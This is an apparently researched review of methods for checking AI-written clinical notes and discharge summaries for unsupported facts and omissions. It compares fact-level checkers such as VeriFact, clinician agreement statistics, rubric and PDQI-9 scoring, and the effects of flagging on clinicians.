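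That case came from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. Patients in its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) also describe errors that clinicians had overlooked. One patient, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. Others worried that scribes would misunderstand people with regional accents or speech difficulties. If they are right, checks against the transcript would be least reliable for those patients. Healthwatch collected only 44 stories, from people who chose to respond, so we can't use them to estimate how common these errors are. Healthwatch also considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

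Conversely, a fact can be correct but missing from the transcript because nobody said it aloud. If the doctor in the knee consultation had asked about allergies and the patient had shaken her head, "no drug allergies" would be correct, but the transcript would contain only the question. Clinicians can reduce this problem by saying their findings aloud, though some will find it awkward to describe patients' appearance in front of them.

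Other information missing from the transcript is in the patient's record. The Augnito note gives the man's age as 54, which nobody mentions in the conversation. The doctor refers to the chart twice, so the age may well have come from there. Checking the record as well would settle that case and might also reveal misheard drug names. But records can be out of date. If the chart still lists a drug that the patient has just said she no longer takes, the checker needs a rule for which source to believe.

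### How much of a doctor's own summary has support?

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, from November 2026, shows how much these gaps can matter. The researchers took 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records, and split the physicians' discharge summaries into 33,522 facts. They had a language model check each fact against earlier notes from the same hospital stay. The notes supported only 18.8% of the facts. They supported 65.4% of the facts in summaries that the language model Llama 3.3 wrote from the same notes, and 63.5% in those written by Med42, a medical language model.

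The physicians' summaries had an average of 32 supported facts, not many fewer than Llama's 34 and Med42's 38. The main difference is that the physicians added 136 unsupported facts, compared with 18 for Llama and 22 for Med42.

The figure is low partly because the checker had to find every meaningful detail of a fact in the notes, and clinical plausibility did not count. The evidence also left out medication orders and structured laboratory results, which physicians would have known. For 86 admissions, the notes were too long for the models, so the researchers dropped the later notes. But dropping them can't explain the low figure, because support for the physicians' facts was even lower, at 14.3%, among the 114 admissions with complete notes.

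Errors by the checker probably explain part of why so few of the physicians' facts were labeled "supported". When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed a sample of the labels, it disagreed with 14% of the "unsupported" ones and 10% of the "supported" ones. If those rates applied to the physicians' facts and Claude was always right, the share with support would rise from 18.8% to about 28%, still far below the models' figures. Clinicians agreed with the checker on 19 of 20 facts, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

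Discharge summaries differ from notes on a single consultation and include plans that physicians make on the last day, so the percentages won't apply to ambient scribes. But the study shows why a lack of support can't by itself count as an error. The physicians would score 0.19 on fact precision and look far less reliable than either model, even though only the physicians knew the patients.

The meaning of an unsupported fact therefore depends partly on who wrote the summary. A physician may have learned it at the bedside, from a test result or from a colleague. The models had only the notes, so anything they added was an inference or an invention, unless the checker made a mistake. Of the 3,603 unsupported facts in Llama's summaries, 946 (26%) also appeared in the physicians' summaries, compared with 15% for Med42. Deleting every unsupported fact from Llama's summaries would have removed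 those 946 facts too. A match does not prove that a fact is true, and a fact without a match may still be true, because physicians leave out many true facts.

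## How far do automatic checkers agree with clinicians, and clinicians with one another?

Researchers usually test an automatic checker by comparing its verdicts with clinicians' verdicts on the same facts. The result also depends on how often the clinicians agree with one another, because a checker can't match two clinicians who give different verdicts on the same fact.

The most detailed clinical data come from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of a checker with the same name. The checker compares the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay with the other notes in the patient's record, rather than with a transcript.

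### How VeriFact works

The language model Llama 3.1 70B first rewrites the summary and every note in the record as atomic facts. For each summary fact, the system retrieves up to 50 record facts that resemble it in meaning or wording. Llama then compares the summary fact with the retrieved facts and gives a verdict with a reason. Embeddings help find the evidence but don't determine whether it supports the summary fact, so their trouble with negation does less harm. If the summary reports chest pain, for example, the system should retrieve a note that the patient has none.

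There are three possible verdicts. The examples come from an AI-written summary about a man with an infected bile duct:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The record fully supports the fact | He has a history of chronic lung disease |
| Not Supported | The record contradicts the fact or supports only part of it | He was intubated because of worsening septic shock (the notes say it was for procedures) |
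| Not Addressed | The record doesn't mention the fact | He was vomiting when he arrived |

In this report, "unsupported" covers both of the last two.

Chung and colleagues tested the system using the records of 100 patients from the MIMIC-III database. Each patient had two summaries, one by a physician and one by Llama. The researchers split both into sentences and, separately, into atomic facts. This gave 13,290 statements in the preprint and 13,070 in the later release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026).

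Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Labelling took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. The majority verdict became the reference. In 478 cases all three clinicians chose different verdicts, and additional clinicians decided the verdict.

Sentences were a poor unit for physicians' writing, because 19.8% of those in physician-written summaries were invalid, meaning that they made no clear statement that could be true or false. Many were fragments or too vague, and others were instructions or questions. Only 0.4% of the atomic facts from the same summaries were invalid, because Llama had rephrased them as full statements. But rephrasing can produce nonsense. Llama took a sentence that listed several tests and findings and extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection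 around the eyes, which such a scan can't show.

Only some of this applies to ambient scribes. VeriFact is limited by its retrieval step, which a transcript checker can skip. With one search method, VeriFact's agreement with clinicians on whether facts in physicians' summaries had support rose from 69.7% with five retrieved facts to 79.1% with fifty. Clinicians also have much less to search in a transcript than in a hospital record, so they should overlook less evidence. But they can still disagree about what counts as support, and using a transcript probably doesn't reduce that problem.

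### Does VeriFact beat clinicians?

These are the preprint's results for AI-written summaries:

| Unit | One clinician with another | VeriFact with the clinicians' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

On atomic facts, VeriFact and the average clinician are practically equal. The preprint's abstract suggests that VeriFact does better, but it compares the 92.7%, which is for sentences, with the 88.5%, which is for atomic facts. *NEJM AI* published the final version in December 2025, and Fox and colleagues give its best result as 93.2% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%). News coverage has also compared this figure with the 88.5%.

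The columns also measure different things. VeriFact's agreement is with the majority verdict of three clinicians, while the clinicians' agreement is with one another. The majority is easier to agree with than a single clinician because it cancels out some individual mistakes. Suppose there were only two verdicts, every clinician was right 93.9% of the time, and their mistakes were independent. Two clinicians would then agree on 88.5% of the facts, but a fourth clinician would agree with the majority of the other three on about 93%. Real mistakes cluster on difficult facts, which narrows this gap. On atomic facts, a typical clinician would therefore probably score between 88.5% and 93% against the majority, and VeriFact's 88.8% is at the low end of that range. For sentences, the same calculation gives a range of 85% to 90%, and VeriFact scores above it.

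The evidence that VeriFact beats clinicians is therefore decent for sentences but weak for atomic facts. A fairer test would score each clinician against a majority of the others. The preprint's figures also come from the best of 72 configurations that the researchers tried on the same patients, but the leading configurations scored so similarly that choosing the best can't have raised the figures much.

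VeriFact did worse on physicians' own summaries, which contain information missing from the available notes. It often labeled facts Not Supported when clinicians labeled them Not Addressed. Merging these two verdicts raised its agreement with clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%. Anyone who only wants to count unsupported facts can merge them.

### Where clinicians disagree most

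Clinicians mostly agreed when a statement had support, and most statements in the AI-written summaries did. But pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time (Gwet's AC1 of 0.09) on atomic facts from those summaries that at least one of the three clinicians labelled Not Supported.

Gwet's AC1 is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If A is the observed share of agreement and E the share expected by chance, then:

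AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E = Σ π(1 − π) / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of possible verdicts, and π is each verdict's share of all labels. An AC1 of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With an A of 34% and an AC1 of 0.09, E is about 27%, so the clinicians agreed on these facts only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa is more familiar than AC1 and has the same form, but it estimates chance agreement differently, and the choice matters when errors are rare. Suppose two clinicians check 100 facts. Both accept 92, both reject 2, and each rejects 3 that the other accepts. They agree on 94% of the facts. Kappa is 0.37, while AC1 is 0.93. Kappa is low because two people who accept nearly everything would often agree by chance. AC1 makes a smaller correction for chance, so it stays high even though the clinicians agreed on only 2 of the 8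 facts that either of them rejected. Chung and colleagues' separate figures for the disputed statements are useful for this reason.

Those figures also need care, because selecting facts that at least one clinician rejected necessarily lowers agreement. If two of the three clinicians accept a fact and one rejects it, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is already close to the observed 34%. Unanimous rejections raise the average, and three-way splits, in which each clinician chooses a different verdict, lower it. All 478 three-way splits were among the 3,402 statements, of every kind, that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported. Together, these figures imply that all three clinicians chose Not Supported for only about 4% to 8% of those statements. Some of the disagreement was only about which negative verdict to use.

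So the reference labels are least reliable for the facts that a checker is supposed to find. Even a few wrong labels can distort a checker's measured performance. If 20 of 1,000 facts are unsupported, a clinician who rejects all 20 and wrongly rejects 1% of the others will reject about 30. A perfect checker would flag only the 20, so it would seem to miss a third of the errors. A majority vote of three clinicians would remove nearly all of these mistakes if they were independent, but not if the clinicians shared a habit, such as rejecting every inference.

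Other studies have found similar disagreement:

- In an audit of 124 urology consultations that Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) describe in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, three urologists judged which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. They had the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement.
- *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had 12 reviewers, including medical students and physiotherapists, judge whether artificially inserted errors were meaningful. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 69.2% of 117 cases, and on only 36.1% in one group of 36.
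- In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), which tests checks for ambient notes, clinicians marking the hallucinated passages in 10 notes reached moderate agreement.

Showing clinicians a model's work first can make agreement look better. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), two clinicians judged conclusions about patient records using evidence that a model had found for them. They agreed with each other on 80% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.69, but each agreed more closely with the model-assisted reference answers (0.87 and 0.81). The reference answers may be good, or the selected evidence may have steered both clinicians towards them.

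Fox and colleagues' check of their own findings has a related weakness. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors that their panel of models had verified, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 candidate errors that the panel had rejected, and the two clinicians called all 13 genuine. Between them, they rejected only one of the 46 items. The panel may have been too strict, or people may tend to accept any error they are asked to confirm. Fox and colleagues say their data can't rule out the second explanation.

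Clinicians who get no such prompts may instead overlook errors. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint in which Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2%. We can't tell from these two figures alone how much of the gap comes from the reviewer's false alarms and how much from errors the clinicians missed.

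### Why high agreement can hide a poor checker

Overall agreement would be a misleading measure even with perfect reference labels, because unsupported facts are rare. In an illustrative case, 20 of 1,000 facts are unsupported, and a checker flags 90% of the unsupported facts (its sensitivity) and accepts 95% of the supported ones (its specificity).

Of 1,000 facts, 20 are unsupported. The checker flags 18 of these, but it also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 supported facts, so 18 of its 67 flags (27%) are correct. It still classifies 949 of the 1,000 facts correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. A program that called every fact supported would be 98% accurate but miss all 20 unsupported facts.

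The share of flags that are right is usually called precision or positive predictive value. (It is different from fact precision, which describes a summary and not a checker.) For a sensitivity s, a specificity c and a share b of unsupported facts, it is:

precision = s·b / (s·b + (1 − c)(1 − b))

The same checker looks far better on a test with more errors in it:

| Unsupported facts per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
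|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 92.5% |

A rate of 20 in 1,000 is not far from the 1.47% of note sentences that Asgari and colleagues counted as hallucinated. Many tests use equal numbers of right and wrong statements, as in the last row. For half of its flags to be right at the rate in the first row, the checker would need a specificity of 98.2%.

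Real evaluations show the same problem. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), an LLM judge marked answers to questions about patient records, and three physicians marked 79 of the same answers. The judge matched the physicians' majority on whether an answer was right or wrong 96.2% of the time, more often than the physicians matched one another. Its agreement was 100% for correct answers but 73% for hallucinations. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a starker case, in a test of a system that advises on children's care. The judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale, but when they had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

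### How well do checkers find unsupported facts?

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that reaches its verdicts without a language model. It splits each statement into four fields (such as a drug, what the statement says about it, a value and a time) and uses embeddings to find the closest statement in the patient's record. Fixed rules then compare the two statements for negation, numbers and order of events. The negation rule, if it works, addresses the main flaw of embeddings, which is that they can treat a statement and its negation as similar.

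The headline result is an F1 score of 0.856 on 3,786 facts from 104 discharge records. But this F1 is for recognizing supported facts. The published figures make it possible to work out all four counts:

| | Supported by the record | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 2,340 | 288 |
| Checker flags | 502 | 656 |

The checker catches 656 of 944 unsupported facts, a recall (sensitivity) of 69.5%, and 57% of its 1,158 flags are correct. Its F1 for unsupported facts is therefore about 0.62. A program that marked every fact as supported would get an F1 of 0.858 for supported facts, slightly higher than the checker's 0.856.

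Language models made these errors when writing the summaries, so the test is more realistic than one with planted errors. But a quarter of the facts were unsupported. If only 20 in 1,000 were unsupported and the checker performed the same otherwise, it would raise about 187 flags, of which 14 would be correct. Clinicians also reviewed the checker's verdicts, which may have made the reference labels agree with the checker more often.

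*MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of about 829,000 medical statements for training and testing checkers. Most of its errors are artificial. The researchers turned wrong answers to exam questions into statements, swapped details such as medications between patient records, and had Llama 3.3 rewrite one sentence of a summary to contradict the source. They also used contradictions from an existing dataset. Each kind of material has roughly equal numbers of true and false statements.

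Lamarche and colleagues trained several models on this data, then tested them on other collections too. One was a sample of the natural errors from the Amazon study, with 82 serious hallucinations and 88 correct statements. The scores are macro-F1, and random guessing would get about 0.5 on sets with equal classes:

| Test set | Origin of the errors | Llama 3 8B, before and after training | HallOumi 8B, before and after training |
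|---|---|---|---|
| MedHal | Mostly artificial | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.37 → 0.90 |
| MEDEC (part) | Inserted by medical students | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.98 |
| Summaries of hospital notes | Made by language models | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.46 → 0.69 |
| Amazon's natural errors | Made by language models | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.64 |

The training made both models excellent at finding errors that people or programs had planted. It didn't help Llama at all on the Amazon errors, and HallOumi, a model made for checking claims, reached only 0.64 on them. FaithLens, a general-purpose checker, did best on the Amazon errors with 0.70, but with 170 statements the margin of error is about 0.07 either way, so the ranking could easily change. The sample also left out inferences and misunderstandings, which are probably harder to judge than serious hallucinations.

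Even the 0.64 looks better than it would in a clinic, because the test used equal numbers of supported and unsupported facts. If that score corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 64% each, a checker given 1,000 facts, 20 of them unsupported, would find about 13 of the 20 and wrongly flag more than 350 supported facts.

*Objectify, Don't Delete* also describes checks that did well enough on planted errors but poorly on real notes. In notes where clinicians had reported misplaced content, only 24% of the flags were right, and the checks found 13% of the problems. Misplaced content isn't hallucination, so these results give little evidence of how well the same checks would find invented facts.

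### What a study should report

A table of the four counts, like the one for Zeba and colleagues' checker, is the most useful thing a study can publish. Readers can use it to calculate sensitivity, specificity and precision, and to estimate precision for notes with fewer errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend such a table for every yes-or-no criterion, along with confidence intervals and separate results for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they split. Separating those results seems essential, given how often clinicians split over unsupported facts. Studies should also report where their errors came from, and show the score for accepting everything next to any accuracy figure.

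Sensitivity is the hardest of these to measure, because someone has to look for errors among the facts that the checker accepted. Abou Mrad and colleagues call for clinicians to review a random sample of accepted facts without seeing the checker's verdicts. But in the illustrative example, only 2 of the 933 accepted facts are unsupported. To find ten errors, a clinician would have to read about 4,700 accepted facts, which would take around 190 hours at the pace of the VeriFact clinicians. Many researchers plant errors instead, partly because it takes far less time.

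## What does a list of unsupported facts tell a reader that a single score does not?

Suppose a clinician is about to sign the note on the patient with the sore knee. An automatic checker gives the note 0.82, and a colleague rates it 4 out of 5. Another checker lists two unsupported facts: "the patient takes ibuprofen twice daily" and "the patient has no drug allergies". All three results are consistent with a note that is mostly right, but only the list shows the clinician which statements to check.

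BN and colleagues present this as an advantage of counting facts, which they say offers explainability that existing methods lack. Explainability can mean several things here, and a list provides some of them better than others:

| What the clinician may want to know | Score of 0.82 or 4 out of 5 | List of unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the error? | Somewhere in the note, if there is one | In the ibuprofen schedule and the allergy status |
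| What evidence did the checker look for? | Unknown | A remark about how often she takes ibuprofen, and one about allergies |
| How serious is it? | Unknown | Unknown, unless the checker also grades each fact |
| What needs correcting? | Unknown | Two statements, though the list doesn't give the right schedule |
| Can the clinician dispute the verdict? | Only by scoring the note again | Yes, by finding the remark in the transcript |

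Fact precision is itself a single score. If the checker reports only that the knee note has a precision of 0.8, the clinician is no better off than with the 0.82. Checking every fact gives the clinician an advantage only if the system also shows the list of unsupported facts.

The main weakness of a plain list is that it doesn't show how serious each error is. A false "no drug allergies" and the invented schedule each count as one error, although the first could lead to a dangerous prescription and the second probably matters less. BN and colleagues report separate results for high-severity errors, but they assign severity by topic. Everything except age and sex counts as high, so all ten facts in the knee note would qualify. For natural high-severity errors, fact alignment by a language model had a correlation of 0.34 with the number of errors, close to its 0.36 for all natural errors. The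 correlation for the single-prompt count was 0.09 for high-severity errors, down from 0.19 for all errors. Fact alignment's result therefore doesn't seem to depend on trivial mistakes about age, though the standard deviation of 0.15 makes that a weak conclusion.

A list of unsupported facts lets readers dispute a checker's verdicts, which matters because checkers are often wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags on answers about European heart guidelines. Only 284 (47%) were true hallucinations, and 235 (39%) were mistakes by the checker. The other 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. The flags could be sorted this way because each one identified a statement to look up, which a low score doesn't do.

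The audit also found that agreement between the study's four arms was a simple sign of which flags to trust. Of the items flagged in all four arms, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one. Two thirds of the confirmed hallucinations were wrong numeric thresholds or changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation, errors so small that they would hardly change a score for the whole answer.

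### The case for a single score

Researchers have scored clinical notes as a whole for years, often with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. A rater gives the note 1 to 5 points for each of nine qualities: how up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent it is. The total therefore runs from 9 to 45. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* applied the instrument to AI-written notes.

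A fact checker doesn't measure most of these qualities. If someone shuffled the statements in the knee note, or repeated each one three times, its fact precision would still be 0.8. But a clinician would find the note much harder to use, and its PDQI-9 score for "organized" or "succinct" would fall.

PDQI-9 also suits many kinds of notes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, an evaluation of an ambient scribe across several specialties, used it instead of another instrument, Q-Note, because of this flexibility. However, PDQI-9 doesn't check for specific components, such as a record of allergies.

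Some of the items are also hard to apply. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, dropped "useful" because the researchers found its definition ambiguous, and "up-to-date" because they hadn't collected the patients' other recent notes.

A total PDQI-9 score can hide a low score for accuracy, the item that matters most. PDQI-9 defines an accurate note as one that is true and free of incorrect information. A note that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else gets 41 out of 45, the same total as a note that scores 1 for being far too long and 5 for everything else, including accuracy. A hospital that uses PDQI-9 to look for hallucinations should at least report the accuracy score separately.

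How well raters agree varies widely. Walker and colleagues tested PDQI-9 on emergency department notes in 2017 and measured a reliability of only r = 0.07. In 2025, Croxford and colleagues developed PDSQI-9, a version for summaries that language models write from patient records. Physicians using it reached an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867, where 1 means perfect agreement and a value near 0 means that the scores don't reliably separate one note from another. The best language model rater, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an ICC of 0.818 with the physicians and took about 22 seconds per summary.

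*A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* shows that evaluators can agree closely on scores that are useless for finding errors. Two groups scored 55 notes on a modified PDQI-9 that included an item for being free from hallucination. On that item, they gave the same score to 74.5% of the notes and never differed by more than one point, yet the ICC was 0.00. This is probably because almost every note got nearly the same score, so the few differences were mostly noise. The ratings may support a claim that the notes were good on the whole, but they can't identify which notes contain hallucinations.

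Across all the items in that study, the ICC ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. Clinicians in the VeriFact study also seldom agreed on the facts that any of them had labelled Not Supported. But when two clinicians disagree about a fact, they at least know which specific statement they disagree about.

A rubric falls between a single score and a list. A judge checks an answer against several criteria one by one, then adds up the results. *When Rubrics Fail* tested rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers to medical questions. Criteria that required checking a specific medical fact accounted for most of the rubrics' ability to tell the two apart, while broad ones such as relevance and completeness contributed little. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed rubrics, the chance of ranking the correct answer above a hard-to-detect hallucination fell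 from 0.79 to 0.66, with ties counted as half. The share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

A rubric can still miss an error that its writer didn't anticipate. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score practically unchanged. The judge was scoring answers to questions, not notes, so it had no transcript to compare them with. If a checker builds its list from the note, nobody has to anticipate the error, because the wrong dose should be on the list.

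### Single scores catch additions and miss omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* is the most thorough comparison of the two approaches on clinical notes, and its results suggest that a language model doesn't have to list facts to notice a hallucination. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes from 117 consultations. Each pair had one clean note and one with a single planted error. The error was an added or altered fact in 202 pairs and a removed fact in 298. The main evaluation used 293 of the omission pairs.

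The eight judges covered every combination of three choices. Depending on the prompt, a judge checked only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It did this either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at ranking a note with an added or altered fact below its clean version, where guessing gives 0.5, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was an omission. So a judge that gives one verdict on the whole note detects hallucinations fairly well, at least when they are planted and there is a clean version for comparison, but it barely detects omissions.

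Without the twin, the judges were no use for finding omissions. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two yes-or-no designs flagged about 40% of the flawed notes, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

The researchers' explanation is that the judge can compare an invented statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves it no text to check. This weakness may be specific to models. The researchers cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

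Rewording the question helped little. Another judge came from the researchers' own commercial product, and its prompt stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that passage lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%, but the judge still wrongly flagged 12.1% of the clean notes. When the judge had to answer without reasoning first, an automated search for better prompts produced no improvement that carried over to new consultations.

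### Running the list in reverse

Listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether each one is in the note did help. Finding hallucinations works in the opposite direction, by listing the facts in the note and checking each one against the transcript.

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues had already developed the idea in *MED-OMIT* (2023) for the Subjective section of notes on ACI-BENCH conversations. GPT-4 extracts facts from the conversation and identifies those that the summary leaves out, wholly or in part. It also lists possible diagnoses and uses them to judge how much each omission matters. A critical fact gets 1 point, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.

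A fact can also matter because it is the only clue to a rare diagnosis. GPT-4 therefore groups the facts that point to the same underlying process, such as inflammation, for or against each diagnosis. Each fact in a group of k gets 1/k points, so a fact that stands alone gets 1. The score for the whole summary is:

score = Σ max(i, u₁, u₂, …)

The sum is over the omitted facts, where i is a fact's importance and each u is the fact's score in one of its groups.

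In one example, a woman with congestive heart failure complains of fatigue and dizziness. The summary leaves out five facts. Her low haemoglobin, a likely cause of fatigue, scores 1, and her slightly reduced heart function scores 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness or trouble lying flat score 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8.

A list lets a clinician disagree with how individual facts are weighted. Doctors ask patients with heart failure about breathlessness and trouble lying flat because these symptoms can show that the condition is getting worse, so many would give the patient's answer much more weight than the detail about two cheeseburgers. A reader can see and change that weight in the list, but can't find it in a total of 1.8.

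Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's answers to most of the questions before giving their own. Schumacher and colleagues also compared their scores with ROUGE and BERTScore and found no significant correlation for GPT-4's summaries. Similarity to a reference note appears to be as poor a guide to omissions as it is to hallucinations.

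The pipeline in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* works the same way but adds more checks. One model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The same procedure can also run in a single call. The program that searched for better prompts wrote an instruction to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. This worked only after the researchers let the judge model reason before answering. The model returns a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

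| | Best whole-note judge | Fact pipeline | Single call that lists facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Ranking of pairs with an omission | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Ranking of pairs with an added or altered fact | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| What the clinician receives | A score | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

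The single call detects more flawed notes and costs about a tenth as much ($0.046 per note against $0.45, with one note per consultation). If 20 of 100 notes had an omission, the single call would flag about 7 of them and 5 clean notes, while the pipeline would flag about 5 of them and 2 clean notes. But when the single call flags a note, the clinician has to compare the whole note with the conversation. When the pipeline flags one, they might only have to check whether it records an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. A busy clinician could reasonably accept missing some flawed notes in exchange for a narrower check, although the study didn't measure how long it takes to act on either kind of flag.

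In the same study, averaging the pipeline's verdicts into one score per note made flawed notes harder to detect. On a held-out set, clean notes scored 0.953 and notes with an omission scored 0.929. The scores were close because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the averaged score detected 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% using the same verdicts.

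Most of the improvement from using a list of facts came from requiring the judge to give a verdict on each one. On the held-out pairs, a judge that scored the whole note ranked omissions correctly with a probability of 0.57. This rose to 0.63 when the researchers put the list in its prompt but still asked for one score, and to 0.79 when they asked for a separate verdict on each fact.

Checking a note against a list of transcript facts can miss inventions, because an invention doesn't remove any of those facts from the note. The pipeline scored only 0.66 at ranking pairs with an added or altered fact, worse than any of the eight whole-note judges. To catch both omissions and inventions, a hospital would also need to check the note's facts against the transcript. The pipeline also caught none of the 57 omissions where the fact still appeared in full elsewhere in the note, usually under a different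 heading.

The pipeline's severity grades are debatable too. A physician on the research team graded ten of the facts behind its flags without seeing those grades and called only one critical. After looking at the context, the physician raised that to six and considered all ten clinically relevant. The researchers designed the pipeline and sell evaluation tools, so an outside test would be useful.

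They tried both methods on 261 real notes from the three commercial scribes that they had audited separately. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission, and the single call flagged 85%. The pipeline also flagged 22% of the notes in which the audit had found nothing, and the single call flagged 44%. Some of those flags may have been right, since real notes leave out more than the audit counted. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it listed a fact that matched the omission. The figure of 34 is approximate because the matching relied on shared words.

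### Is the stated reason the real one?

The explanation that comes with a flagged fact may not be what led the model to flag it, even though it makes the flag easy to trust. For example, a language model might mark "no drug allergies" as unsupported and add "the patient never discusses allergies." The model generated both the verdict and the explanation, and the explanation can be true even if the model reached the verdict some other way.

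Alignment by embeddings is more transparent in this respect, because the checker can show the pair of facts it matched, and that match causes the verdict. The match may still be a bad reason for the verdict, since similar facts don't always support each other.

More than one passage may also justify the same verdict. In the rumour study by Akhter and colleagues, annotators mostly agreed on whether a small claim was true, false or unverified (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the overlap between the passages they chose as evidence was far from perfect. One way to test a cited passage is to delete it from the transcript and run the check again. If the verdict doesn't change, either the passage didn't cause it or another one was enough.

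Akhter and colleagues also found that confident wrong verdicts on small claims harmed the verdict on the whole claim more than abstaining did, so it would be sensible to let a checker mark a fact as undecided instead of forcing it into one of two groups.

A short list can also create false confidence. If a checker returns two facts, the clinician may correct those two and sign, although the list doesn't show whether the checker missed a third error. *CARE*, which marks summary sentences that probably lack support and source sentences that the summary probably omits, missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents, depending on the dataset. Its developers set the thresholds so that, on average, it should leave at most 15% of a document's omissions unmarked, but even at that rate, a document with dozens of omissions will rarely have every one marked.

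### Do flags help clinicians catch errors?

BN and colleagues illustrate their claim about explainability with an example of aligned facts, but they didn't test whether clinicians who see the list correct more errors or work faster. The most relevant evidence so far is a small experiment of this kind by CARE's developers. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries, 37 with CARE's marks and 38 without. They highlighted important content that the summaries had left out and edited the summaries.

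| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or marked by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The headline result, a rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, counts every omission that CARE marked, even if the clinician ignored it. CARE's marks alone covered 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3%. The second row is a better test of whether the marks changed what clinicians noticed. All three clinicians improved, but the overall gain of about 10 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They highlighted only about half of the source sentences that CARE had marked, so they either disagreed with the rest or overlooked them.

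Clinicians edited hallucinated sentences at similar rates whether or not CARE had flagged them. They may have learned to discount the flags because most were wrong. The published error rates imply that only about 28% of the flagged sentences in ACI-BENCH summaries, and 39% in the hospital summaries, contained a hallucination according to the reference labels. It is also possible that there were too few hallucinations to show a difference, since they made up only about 4% to 6% of the sentences.

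It is also unclear whether the marks improved the finished summaries. No clinician scored the summaries, and an automatic check found that omissions fell by similar amounts in both groups. The study's most encouraging result is that the extra marks added no time.

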